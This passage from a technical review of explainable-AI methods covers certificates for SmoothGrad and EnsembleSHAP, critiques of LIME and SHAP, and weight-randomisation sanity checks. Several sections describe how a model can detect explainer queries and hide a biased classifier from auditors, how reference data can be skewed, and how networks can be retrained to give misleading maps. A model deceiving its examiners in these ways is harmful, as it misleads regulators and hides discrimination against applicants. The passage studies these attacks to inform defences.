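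When the researchers replaced softmax with a form of attention whose weights need not add up to 1, the higher learning rate made attention maps more stable too. This supports their diagnosis, but they do not offer the replacement as a finished remedy. The gain depends heavily on which function replaces softmax, and the change makes existing pretrained weights unusable.

### Certificates

All the evidence so far comes from attacks that failed or partly failed, and a better attack might succeed. A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated budget can alter the explanation by more than a stated amount. Random noise makes simple certificates possible. If a gradient component always lies between 0 and 1, and SmoothGrad averages it over normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, then changing the input by $\delta$ moves the average by at most

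$$2 \, \Phi_N\!\left(\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{2\sigma}\right) - 1$$

where $\Phi_N$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the two points in the example of the maximum, with $\sigma = 0.1$, the formula gives 0.056, which is exactly the change from 0.528 to 0.472. The guarantee does not depend on how the network computes its output or on how clever the attacker is. A program that estimates the average from samples has to add a margin for random error.

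Such guarantees are hard to use for images because images have so many dimensions. Suppose a standard ImageNet input has pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, and the noise has $\sigma = 0.25$, which is already very visible. Changing every value by 8 brightness units out of 255 produces a change of length about 12. The formula then limits the movement only to practically 1, which is no guarantee. To limit the movement to 0.1, the change must be no longer than 0.063. That allows a change of about 16 units in a single value, but only 0.04 of a unit in each value if the attacker changes all of them. More specialised certificates may do better.

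Certificates of this kind cover attacks that change the explanation but keep the prediction. In *EnsembleSHAP*, Wang and Jia (2026) write that existing theory is largely restricted to such attacks, citing Wang and Kong (2024) and a 2025 paper by Anani and co-authors on certifying individual pixels with random smoothing. Wang and Jia's own certificate addresses an attacker who changes the prediction and tries to keep the explanation looking normal.

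It applies to models that classify many reduced copies of an input and take a vote. Each copy keeps a random set of $k$ of the $d$ words and masks the rest. The score of word $i$ is

$$\alpha_i = \frac{1}{d} \, \Pr(\text{a copy votes for the winning label} \mid \text{the copy contains word } i)$$

Suppose a review has four words, each copy keeps three, and the classifier labels a copy "negative" exactly when it contains "awful". Three of the four possible copies are then labelled "negative". "Awful" scores 0.25 and each other word scores 0.167, and the four scores add up to 0.75, the share of copies labelled "negative". The scores correctly rank "awful" first, and Wang and Jia prove that this ranking always agrees with the ranking by Shapley values for the same ensemble. The sizes of the scores are less informative, because the three words that have no effect on any label still receive two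 thirds of the credit.

The certificate works because an attacker who changes a few words can affect only the copies that contain at least one of them. To change the winning label, the attacker has to change the votes of enough of those copies, which tends to raise the scores of the changed words. Wang and Jia use the original votes to calculate a minimum number of changed words that must be among the $e$ highest-scored words after any successful attack on at most $T$ words. They tested this on three text datasets with a BERT classifier, masking 80% of the words and using 10,000 copies per text. The share of changed words guaranteed to be among the $e$ highest-scored increased with $e$ and decreased with $T$.

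Wang and Jia also tested EnsembleSHAP on real attacks. On film reviews containing hidden trigger words, its five highest-scored words included 89% of the triggers on average, compared with 49% for Shapley values. The comparison somewhat favors EnsembleSHAP, because the Shapley values explained the underlying classifier. Computing them for the ensemble would have taken too much computing power. EnsembleSHAP scores the words in well under a second because it reuses the votes, but the vote itself requires about 1,000 runs of the classifier in the standard setting. Most deployed models do not use such a vote, and Wang and Jia leave provably secure explanations for other models to future research.

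## Altered models and reference data: LIME, SHAP and fine-tuned networks

The attacks so far change only the input. A model's owner can also change the model or the reference data, which affects the explanations of every input. LIME and SHAP are common targets because both query the model on artificial records. Their scores also vary without interference, so a tester needs to know how much before blaming an owner.

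### LIME and SHAP when nobody interferes

Both methods usually estimate their scores from a random sample of altered records, so a new sample gives new scores. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) lists the default number of queries per explanation as 500 for SHAP and 5,000 for LIME. Suppose a program estimates the Shapley values of $x_1 x_2$ at $(1, 1)$, with baseline $(0, 0)$, from 11 random orders of the two features. The feature that comes second in each order gets the full credit of 1, so the true value for each feature is ½. Because 11 is odd, one feature always gets a higher estimate than the other, and which one depends on the random seed. The typical error with $n$ orders is $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.15 for 11 orders and 0.05 for 100. Fixing the seed makes the result reproducible but no more accurate.

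Scores can also differ between inputs that are close together. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measure this with

$$\hat{L}(x) = \max_{\|x' - x\| \le \epsilon} \frac{\|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|_2}{\|x - x'\|_2}$$

This is the constant $L$ from the definition of stability, measured around one input instead of over all pairs of inputs. They searched for the worst $x'$ with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next one. They limited the search to 40 explanations per input for LIME and SHAP and 200 for faster methods. The COMPAS dataset of criminal defendants contains categorical data, for which a tiny change makes little sense, so they compared each of its records only with other real records nearby.

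On a toy problem with two features, LIME and SHAP gave similar scores at neighbouring points for a linear classifier but very different ones for a small neural network. On handwritten digits, small changes to the input affected every method tested, LIME most of all. The researchers conclude that methods that query the model on altered inputs are more prone to instability than gradient-based ones.

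Two features of the test make that conclusion less certain. First, LIME relies on random samples. If two runs on the same input differ by 0.05, then two inputs 0.001 apart will get a ratio of about 50 from the sampling alone. A tester should therefore also rerun the method on identical inputs. Second, the formula lets the model's prediction change between the two inputs. For most of the tables, the model was a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Its output jumps whenever a feature crosses a threshold, so part of the measured instability may come from the model.

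Adding noise can make LIME's scores more stable, as it does for gradient maps. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that SmoothGrad and a variant of LIME called C-LIME satisfy the definition of stability with $L = G / (2\sigma)$, where $G$ is the model's largest gradient and $\sigma$ sets the size of the noise. $L$ does not depend on the number of features. If $G = 10$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, $L$ is 50, so the scores for two inputs 0.01 apart can differ by up to 0.5.

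### Exact Shapley values and irrelevant features

More samples bring SHAP's estimates closer to the exact Shapley values, but Huang and Marques-Silva argue in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) that the exact values can mislead too. They call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features whose values guarantee that prediction.

Their example has three yes-or-no features. The output is $x_2$ if $x_1 = 1$, and $x_3$ if $x_1 = 0$. At $(1, 0, 1)$ the output is 0, and the values of $x_1$ and $x_2$ alone guarantee it, so $x_3$ is irrelevant. Yet if all eight possible inputs are equally likely, the Shapley value of $x_3$ is ⅛, because learning that $x_3 = 1$ raises the average output as long as $x_1$ is unknown.

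At $(1, 1, 1)$ the output is 1. The values of $x_1$ and $x_2$ are enough to guarantee this, and so are the values of $x_2$ and $x_3$, so all three features are relevant. But the Shapley value of $x_1$ is 0 because two effects cancel. Learning that $x_1 = 1$ raises the average output from ¾ to 1 if only $x_2$ is already known, and lowers it from ¾ to ½ if only $x_3$ is already known.

A single model can have both problems. Suppose it applies this function to two separate groups of three features, with values $(1, 1, 1)$ in the first group and $(1, 0, 1)$ in the second, and adds the results. Shapley values add when functions are added, so a relevant feature in the first group scores 0 and an irrelevant feature in the second scores ⅛. Ranking the features by score therefore puts the irrelevant one higher.

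Huang and Marques-Silva found the same reversal in two yes-or-no functions of only four features. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that for every even number of features from four up, there is a function for which Shapley values give an irrelevant feature a non-zero score and a relevant one zero on the same input. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) checks all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. The most common problem it lists occurs in more than 99% of them, and two others occur in more than 55%. Most of these functions are arbitrary tables of zeros and ones, so the percentages are weak evidence about trained models.

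Whether such scores are wrong depends on the question being asked. A Shapley value measures how the average output changes as the features' values become known, and the value of $x_3$ is informative to someone who does not know $x_1$. But a non-zero score does not prove that the feature was necessary for the prediction. Like the impossibility theorem for complete and linear methods, these examples show limits on what a reader can infer from a score.

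The SHAP software also introduces error through its estimates. Huang and Marques-Silva compared these estimates with exact values on 3,200 inputs from six small datasets, and the two feature rankings matched fully for only 3.5% of the inputs. This standard is strict, because with ten features a single swapped pair out of 45 counts as a mismatch. On 70% of the inputs, SHAP put at most eight pairs in the wrong order.

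### A model that recognises the queries

A dishonest owner can take advantage of the artificial records. Slack and colleagues imagine a company that wants to deploy a biased classifier $f$ and has to let customers and regulators query it. The company deploys this instead:

$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like a real record} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\psi$ is an unbiased classifier that uses a foil, a feature unrelated to the sensitive one. The altered model gives real applicants the biased decision but answers most queries from LIME or SHAP with the output of $\psi$.

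The company needs a program that distinguishes real records from artificial ones. Slack and colleagues altered copies of real records the way LIME or SHAP does, labelled the copies as artificial, and trained a random forest to tell them from the originals. The LIME copies had random noise in every column, while the SHAP copies had values from a set of ten typical records in some columns.

The trick works even on exact Shapley values. Suppose a record has a race column, a foil column and nine other columns, and the program detects when those nine mix values from two people. The score depends on the foil if they do, and on race if they don't. SHAP compares an applicant with one reference person who differs in every column, and switches the columns one at a time in random order. Switching race changes the score only if it happens before or after all of the nine other columns switch, which is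 the case in a fifth of the orders. Race therefore gets a Shapley value of 0.2 and the foil gets 0.8, although race alone decides the score of every real applicant. With more columns, race would get even less.

In the experiments, the biased classifier used only the sensitive feature. Each percentage is the share of held-out records on which the attack moved that feature out of first place.

| Dataset | Sensitive feature | LIME, one foil | SHAP, one foil | SHAP, two foils |
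|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS: 6,172 defendants in Florida | Race | 100% | 84% | 67% |
| Communities and Crime: 1,994 US communities | Share of white residents | 100% | 100% | 71% |
| German Credit: 1,000 loan applicants | Gender | 91% | 85% | Not tested |

With two foils, the innocent classifier answered "yes" if exactly one of them was 1. This worked about as well against LIME as using one foil. It worked less well against SHAP because SHAP scores must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. If no single feature accounts for that difference, SHAP spreads it over several, and the sensitive feature more often still ranks first.

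The LIME results are convincing because the altered model made the same prediction as the biased one on every held-out record. The models built to fool SHAP agreed with the biased classifier on only 91% of records in COMPAS, 80% in German Credit and 75% in Communities and Crime. On the rest, the program had presumably mistaken a real record for an artificial one. If the innocent classifier agrees with the biased one half the time by chance, the 25% disagreement on Communities and Crime means that the innocent classifier handled about half of the real records. For those records, an explanation that names the foil is correct, so the 100% in the table overstates how often SHAP was fooled.

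On COMPAS, the attack on LIME worked once the program's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, exceeded about 0.8. The attack on SHAP began to have an effect at about 0.45 but hid race completely only when the program was very accurate. Changing LIME's settings made no difference, and neither did giving SHAP 5 or 15 typical records instead of 10. Switching methods did help, because models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP.

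### Choosing the reference data

An owner who cannot touch the model may still control SHAP's reference data. If the model is linear and the weight of feature $i$ is $w_i$, the Shapley value has a simple form:

$$\phi_i = w_i \, (x_i - \bar{x}_i)$$

where $\bar{x}_i$ is the feature's average in the reference data. Suppose a hiring model takes 2 points off every woman's score. If half of the reference records are women, a female applicant sees an attribution of −1 for gender. If all of them are women, she sees 0, because the score now compares her only with other women.

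An examiner would notice a reference sample without men, but a smaller bias can pass as chance. If half of the population is female, about 5% of random samples of 25 people contain at least 17 women. An owner who draws a few dozen samples can probably find one this skewed, and reporting it shrinks the attribution from −1 to −0.64. Larger reference samples limit the effect of this selection. With 1,000 records, the most skewed 5% of samples start at only 52.6% female, which gives an attribution of −0.95.

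*Fooling SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that searches for a reference sample that lowers the sensitive feature's attribution but still resembles a random draw closely enough to pass statistical tests. The obvious protection is for examiners to choose the reference data themselves, but they need access to suitable records.

### Repairs for methods that sample

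Most repairs are designed to prevent the model from detecting the queries. One, on-manifold sampling, fills in the missing columns only with values that fit the known columns. In the nine-column example, sampling this way would eliminate the mixtures, so the innocent classifier would never run.

Realistic values are hard to generate because each set of known columns needs its own prediction of the rest. Blesch, Wright and Watson (2023), in *Unfooling SHAP and SAGE*, instead use knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the columns made so that swapping any set of columns for their copies leaves the joint distribution of the table unchanged. The owner's program could not tell perfect knockoffs from real data, but in practice their quality is limited by the statistical model that generates them.

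All such repairs change what the scores mean. Suppose a model uses income and ignores tax, and tax is always 40% of income. Anyone who knows the tax can work out the income, so on-manifold Shapley values split the credit equally between the two. Race can likewise get a non-zero score when the model ignores it, if race is correlated with income. An examiner therefore cannot tell from such a score whether the model uses race.

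Carmichael and Scheirer (2022), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, look for signs of the attack by comparing the model's answer to each query with its answers to similar real records. If the answer is unusual, they leave the query out of the explanation. This is less reliable when an artificial record has no close real neighbours, because a model that has not been tampered with may also give unusual answers there.

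The experiment by Slack and colleagues has become a standard test for repairs. *SHLIME* (2025) reprints its COMPAS results for comparison, and Rawal and colleagues reran it on all three datasets. Their own method, Rule of Thumb, makes no artificial queries. It takes real records with the model's recorded outputs $C(x)$ and fits one function $f_j$ per feature so that

$$C(x) \approx F\Big(G + \sum_{j \in J} f_j(x_j)\Big)$$

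holds as well as possible for every subset $J$ of the features. $G$ is a constant and $F$ turns the sum into a probability. The score of feature $j$ is $f_j(x_j)$, which measures how much knowing that feature helps to predict the output. The table shows how often each method ranked the sensitive feature first. Rule of Thumb has two columns because the models built to fool LIME differ from those built to fool SHAP.

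| Dataset and number of foils | LIME | Rule of Thumb on the same model | SHAP | Rule of Thumb on the same model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, one | 0% | 100% | 1.9% | 100% |
| COMPAS, two | 0.3% | 100% | 35% | 100% |
| Communities and Crime, one | 0% | 89.5% | 4% | 90.5% |
| Communities and Crime, two | 0% | 91% | 1% | 90% |
| German Credit, one | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

This is a large improvement, and the method is fast because it needs no further queries after one round of fitting. But the test favors the method. The biased classifier uses a single feature, so the feature that best predicts the output is also the one the model relies on. If a model used only income, Rule of Thumb would still assign some importance to race wherever race helps to predict income. It can also miss a dependence completely. If the output is 1 when exactly one of two balanced, independent features is 1,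 neither feature alone helps to predict the output, so both score zero.

Nobody designed these altered models to fool Rule of Thumb, so the experiment is not an adaptive attack. An owner who supplies the records could try selecting ones in which race almost always coincides with some harmless feature. The results also come from the method's inventors.

### Networks retrained to give misleading maps

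Gradient-based methods do not sample artificial records in this way, but an owner can still manipulate them by retraining the network. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, started from image classifiers that other researchers had already trained on ImageNet. They continued the training with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{fool}}$$

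The first term penalises wrong labels, and the second penalises heat maps that differ from what the owner wants. Three versions of the second term are designed to produce uninformative maps. One makes the map highlight the border of every image, and the other two use the same top-k and centre-of-mass goals as the attacks by Ghorbani and colleagues. A fourth version swaps the maps for two classes, so that the explanation of "African elephant" highlights a fire engine in the same picture and vice versa.

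The table shows the share of images on which each attack succeeded. The first three goals were measured on 10,000 test images, and the last on 200 composite pictures of elephants and fire engines. The LRP maps show relevance at the last convolutional stage.

| Goal | Method | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlight the border | LRP | 87.5% | 83.2% | 26.6% |
| Highlight the border | Grad-CAM | 89.2% | 97.3% | 81.8% |
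| Hide the top pixels | LRP | 96.3% | 61.5% | 53.8% |
| Hide the top pixels | Grad-CAM | 96.0% | 99.9% | 98.3% |
| Move the centre of mass | LRP | 99.9% | 63.3% | 51.9% |
| Move the centre of mass | Grad-CAM | 81.0% | 67.3% | 72.7% |
| Give the elephant the fire engine's map | LRP | 94.5% | 34.0% | 0.0% |
| Give the elephant the fire engine's map | Grad-CAM | 1.0% | 76.0% | 4.0% |

Heo and colleagues set a separate success threshold for each goal, so the rows for different goals are not comparable. But spoiling a map was clearly easier than replacing it with a specific false one. The attacks also transferred unevenly between explanation methods. On ResNet-50, retraining to fool LRP moved Grad-CAM maps to the border on 42% of images, while retraining to fool Grad-CAM moved LRP maps there on less than 1%.

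The attack works on images the network never saw in training, so the owner does not need to know which image a user will want explained. The retrained networks lost between 0.2 and 3.1 percentage points of accuracy. But similar accuracy is weak evidence that two models work alike. Rawal and colleagues trained two random forests to imitate Amazon's product rankings, and both were 69% accurate. A standard measure of importance attributed 85% of one forest's decision to whether the brand was Amazon's own, compared with 26% for the other.

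A retrained network might therefore have started to use the border. Heo and colleagues tested this kind of possibility on a DenseNet-121 retrained to hide its top Grad-CAM pixels. They disturbed parts of each image in order of importance and measured how fast the class score fell. When they followed the original map's order, the score fell almost equally fast for both networks. When they followed the new map's order, it fell more slowly than in a random order. The retrained network still seemed to need the same parts of the image, so the new map was unfaithful. Comparing two networks on the same disturbed images also partly avoids the usual weakness of such tests.

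Adding noise to the retrained weights did not reveal the manipulation, and adversarial training did not prevent it. SmoothGrad was harder to fool. Getting convincing false maps from it meant losing about 10 percentage points of top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose true label is among the network's five best guesses.

A check on ordinary images would also miss a backdoor that leaves the explanations normal until its trigger appears.

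### Derivatives that the data leave free

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, explain why retraining can move the maps without moving the predictions. Their simplest example is a bank whose loan model gives gender a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1. The bank adds a third column for tax, which is always 0.4 times income. It can then add

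$$1000 \times (0.4 \times \text{income} - \text{tax})$$

to the score. This is zero for every real applicant, so no decision changes. But the weights are now 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for tax, and an explanation based on the gradient suggests that gender hardly matters.

The general theorem assumes that real data lie on a smooth surface $S$ with $d$ dimensions inside a space with $D$ dimensions, where $d$ is much smaller than $D$. Photographs plausibly satisfy this, because nearly all combinations of pixel values look like noise. Let $g$ be any classifier with bounded derivatives and $h^t$ any target explanation. Then some other classifier $\tilde{g}$ satisfies

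$$\tilde{g}(x) = g(x) \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{1}{D} \, \|\nabla \tilde{g}(x) - h^t(x)\|^2 \le \frac{d}{D} \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in } S$$

once both gradient and target are on a scale from −0.5 to 0.5. The values of $\tilde{g}$ on the surface fix its derivatives in the $d$ directions along the surface. In the other $D - d$ directions, the owner can choose the derivatives freely by adding a term that is zero on the surface and changes at the desired rate away from it. Those components can match the target exactly, and each of the remaining $d$ has a squared error of at most 1. With 3,000 pixel values and a surface of 30 dimensions, the average squared error is at most 0.01. The paper proves similar results for gradient times input and one version of LRP.

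The theorem shows only that such a classifier exists. To find one, Anders and colleagues retrained networks on MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10. Their loss penalised any change in the outputs and any difference between the explanation and a picture of the number 42. The resulting explanations had a structural similarity to the 42 of about 0.8, where 1 means identical, while accuracy changed by only about 0.2%. A single retrained network could distort the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients explanations at the same time.

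These explanations describe the altered loan model's behaviour on people who do not exist. They are arguably still correct, because the model would respond strongly to a change in tax at constant income, but no applicant can make that change. The fraud in this small example is fairly easy to spot. For a man with an income of 1, gradient times input gives 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −400 for tax. An examiner who knew that tax depends on income could add the last two entries and get 0.1, as before.

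The proposed remedy removes the free directions from the explanation by projecting the gradient at each input onto the directions that run along the data surface. In the loan example, the original and altered models then get the same explanation, and gender is visible again: 0.90 for gender, 0.09 for income and 0.03 for tax. However, tax now gets a small score even in the model that ignored it, a drawback that on-manifold sampling also has for SHAP.

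For images, the surface has to be estimated. For the two simpler datasets, Anders and colleagues fitted a flat plane through each image's nearest neighbours in the training set. CIFAR-10 images were too far apart for this, so they trained another network to learn the surface, which took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. They describe the same task for ImageNet as computationally demanding and difficult. When they retrained networks to fool the projected explanations, the maps moved much less towards the target than without projection.

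An error in the estimated surface could restore some of the manipulation. If the estimated plane in the loan example is tilted by only 0.06 degrees in an unlucky direction, the bank's factor of 1,000 produces a false contribution of about 1.1, larger than the true weight of gender. The bank could also choose a larger factor, so the remedy needs a limit on how steep the model may be away from the data.

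## Tests with random weights and planted features

Faithfulness is harder to test than stability because nobody knows what an ordinary network relied on for a given prediction. Researchers get around this in two ways. They can change something that must matter, such as the network's weights, and check whether the explanation changes too. They can also build training data that forces the network to use a feature they chose, and check whether the explanation points to that feature.

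### Randomising the weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced the randomisation test. A network's weights contain everything it has learned from its training data, so if a method produces almost the same map for a trained network as for one with random weights, the map cannot be describing anything the network learned.

Adebayo and colleagues ran their largest experiment on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. They computed a heat map, replaced the weights of the top layer with random numbers, and computed the map again. They then randomised the next block of layers down, and continued for 17 stages, until no trained weights remained. In a variant, they randomised one layer at a time and kept the trained weights in the others, to show which layers a map depends on. They also ran both versions on small networks for MNIST and FashionMNIST.

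They compared the maps by rank correlation, with and without the signs of the scores, and by two measures of visual similarity. One of these, SSIM, compares two images patch by patch and equals 1 if they are identical. When they compared maps of pure noise with real maps, every measure was close to 0, so a clearly positive value means that two maps share some structure.

Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially as the weights became random, so these two methods passed. Guided backpropagation failed, because its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map pixel by pixel, failed too. For a network that estimates a child's age from an X-ray of the hand, the guided backpropagation map was practically identical to the map from a network of the same design with random weights. A doctor could not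 use such a map to check what the network had learned in training.

A map like this can still look convincing. Adebayo and colleagues compared several methods with an edge detector, a standard image-processing program that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no model. Its output looked strikingly similar to some of the saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation. In a photograph of a bird, the edges outline the bird, so a viewer who expects the network to rely on the bird may take the outline as confirmation.

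The gradient of a convolutional network can mark edges even if the network is untrained. Suppose a network slides a fixed filter along a row of pixels and sums $\text{ReLU}(x_{i+1} - x_i)$. For the row $(0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1)$, only the unit at the jump is on, so the gradient is $(0, 0, -1, 1, 0, 0)$, which marks the edge. Adebayo and colleagues make the same argument for images and a network with one convolutional layer. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are on, and this pattern is constant within a uniform area but changes at an edge.

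### Maps with and without signs

For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the test result depends on whether the comparison includes the signs of the scores. A bird remained visible in the maps after several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomized, and the rank correlation between absolute scores stayed high. The rank correlation between signed scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

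Both methods multiply by the input (or by its difference from the baseline), and the input does not change when the weights do. If 80% of a picture's pixels are black, with value 0, and the rest are white, then multiplying it by two unrelated sets of random gradients gives two maps in which every black pixel scores 0. When pixels are ranked by absolute value, the black ones tie for last in both maps, and the rank correlation is about 0.98, even though the maps agree only on where the white pixels are. With signs kept, each white pixel ranks above or below the black ones at random, and the expected correlation is 0.

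There is a good argument for keeping the signs in integrated gradients, because they show whether a pixel raised (positive) or lowered (negative) the class score. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, cite a 2018 note in which Sundararajan and Taly found that integrated gradients passes the test once the signs are included. But if the software displays absolute values, its users see the version that barely changes, so it seems best to test a map in the form people will see.

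### Shuffled labels

Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the labels of all the training images and trained each network until it predicted the shuffled labels of more than 95% of them. A network can do this only by memorising the training images, and its accuracy on new images is no better than guessing. The researchers then compared its maps for the test images with those of a network trained on the true labels.

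Gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps again changed substantially. Guided backpropagation maps changed visibly but still had positive scores over most of the digit. Integrated gradients and gradient times input maps changed mainly in sign, and the digit remained easy to recognise. Someone who saw only the maps from the network trained on shuffled labels could easily have accepted them as explanations of a working classifier.

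This is weaker evidence than it appears, because a faithful map would highlight the strokes whether the labels were true or shuffled. A network that has memorised the label "7" for a particular picture of a 0 still has to recognise that picture, and it can only use the strokes to do so, because everything else is black.

### How far the result depends on the task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, raise a similar objection to randomising the weights. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so the right map for a trained network highlights the digit, and a random network may also respond mainly to it. The two maps may therefore look alike because of the image, not the explanation method. They suspect that ImageNet has the same problem to a lesser degree, because its photographs tend to show one object near the centre.

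In the language of causal inference, the task is a confounder: it determines both what the network learns and which images the tester uses. Yona and Greenfeld therefore measure the effect of training on a map as an average over several tasks $t$:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \Pr(t \mid x) \, \big[ g(f_t, x) - g(f_0, x) \big]$$

Here $f_t$ is a network trained on task $t$, $f_0$ is a random network, and $\Pr(t \mid x)$ is the probability that image $x$ came from task $t$. The original test is the special case with a single, ordinary task.

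They then designed tasks for which trained and random networks ought to have different maps. In the first, half of the MNIST digits are missing their bottom half, and the network has to distinguish whole digits from halved ones. In the second, some pictures contain a rectangle or a circle next to the digit. One network learns to classify the shape and another the digit, each with 99% accuracy. The third task uses pairs of small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso beside a baboon, where the label depends only on the photograph that belongs to one of five particular classes. A ResNet-18 reached about 77% accuracy on these pairs.

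Guided backpropagation passed all three tests. Its maps for the trained networks differed from those for random ones and, in the two tasks with several objects, highlighted the correct object. For the espresso and baboon, the random network's map covered both photographs, while the trained network's map covered only the espresso. The plain gradient did equally well, so Yona and Greenfeld see no reason to prefer either method based on randomisation tests.

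These results refute the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the weights. They do not show that it is safe to use on ordinary photographs, where Adebayo and colleagues found that its maps hardly changed when the weights were randomized. The evidence is also limited to example pictures, with no success rates. The tests compare maps from different networks, so they do not check whether the maps differ between classes. According to Nie and colleagues, a trained network filters guided backpropagation maps in much the same way for every class. Such a map could leave out the baboon and still look the same whether a user asked about "espresso" or "banana".

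In *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, Chaszczewicz (2023) reasonably concludes from this exchange that a failed test shows that, for a certain combination of method and task, the network's design alone is enough to produce something that looks like an explanation. This is a good reason to avoid the method for that task, but it does not show that the method is insensitive to weights in general.

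The choice of network matters as well. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, randomised the weights of three networks that locate and name objects in photographs. They rated the maps for 15 images by eye, on criteria such as whether a random network's map looked like the output of an edge detector. Guided backpropagation and integrated gradients got identical ratings on two of the networks, but guided backpropagation did much worse on the third, Faster R-CNN. The researchers conclude that the network matters more than the explanation method. However, EfficientDet-D0, the network with the best ratings, contains no ReLUs. Guided backpropagation differs from the plain gradient only at ReLUs, so the two methods are identical on this network, and the good ratings there are little evidence of how well guided backpropagation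 itself works.

### Noisy maps and unchanged layers

Researchers soon used the randomisation test to rank methods, treating a larger change in the map as better. Binder and colleagues argue against this. They covered the highest-scored regions of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with blurred patches and measured how far the class score fell. By this measure, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, nearly the reverse of the randomisation ranking.

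One reason for the discrepancy is that the test rewards noise. If two maps $A$ and $B$ have the same average brightness in a patch, their SSIM there is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. Consider a method that ignores the network and always returns the same edge map, with variance 1. Its maps before and after randomisation are identical, so it scores 1 and fails. Now add fresh random noise with variance 3 to every map. The covariance is still 1 but each variance rises to 4, so the score drops to about 0.25. The method depends on the weights as little as before, yet it appears to have improved. A method that returned nothing but noise would get a nearly perfect score.

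Gradient maps of deep ReLU networks are noisy, which may account for some of their success in the test. The pure-noise method passes this test but fails stability tests. The constant loan explanation in the first section does the opposite, since no attack on stability can change it. Both methods are useless.

The other reason is the order in which layers are randomised. When only the top layers are random, the lower ones still work as trained. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, no layer above them can. A faithful map should then give the grass a score near zero before and after randomisation. Strong responses also tend to stay important. Suppose the lower layers contain two groups of units of equal size, and every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in the other. If random weights give the strong group a positive total contribution, the probability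 that the weak group contributes at least as much is only about 3%.

Networks with skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output, show this most clearly. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer near the top of a ResNet-34, the network's scores for the 1,000 classes stayed strongly correlated with the original ones. The network was still doing much the same thing, so an explanation method whose results changed completely would have been wrong.

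They conclude that the test should be used only to check whether randomisation affects the explanation at all. This seems right, but their evidence does not explain guided backpropagation's failure. The argument about lower layers applies only while some layers keep their trained weights, whereas the maps of the hand X-ray stayed the same after every weight had become random. The tests with blurred patches are themselves biased towards maps that outline a large object. Binder and four of his co-authors helped to invent LRP, one of the methods that rank poorly in the randomisation test.

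Even as a yes-or-no test, randomisation is easy to pass. A method that returned the gradient map upside down would pass as easily as the gradient itself, because upside-down maps change just as much when the weights do. The test also cannot expose a dishonest model owner. Heo and colleagues retrained networks so that the Grad-CAM maps highlighted the border of every image, and those maps would pass because they depend on the weights by design.

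### Revised randomisation tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) propose two repairs in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Smooth MPRT (model parameter randomisation test) reduces noise by sampling repeatedly. In the SSIM example, averaging 100 maps would cut the noise variance from 3 to 0.03 and return the score to 0.97, so the method that ignores the network would correctly fail again.

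Efficient MPRT does not use a similarity measure. It randomises the whole network at once and checks whether the explanation becomes more complex, for instance by spreading its scores over more pixels. Pure noise and a fixed edge map both fail this test because they are as complex before randomisation as after it. The test assumes that a random network has a more complex explanation than a trained one, which need not be true. For example, a trained linear model with weights $(1, 1)$ spreads its gradient evenly over two features, while a random one with weights $(5, 0.1)$ has a simpler gradient, concentrated on one.

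An earlier version of the work, *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023), reports that both repairs made the results more reliable. But neither repair changes what a pass means, because the upside-down gradient would still do as well as it did before.

### Planting a feature

A planted-feature test can establish more because the tester knows roughly what the right explanation is. The patches Subramanya and colleagues used were a known cause of a wrong prediction. Planting a feature in the training data likewise provides a known cause for predictions the network has learned to make.

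Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, imagine an engineer checking a network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. She doesn't know that the network relies on a tag that one hospital prints on its images. The paper cites a real case in which a network for detecting hip fractures turned out to rely on which scanner had taken the picture.

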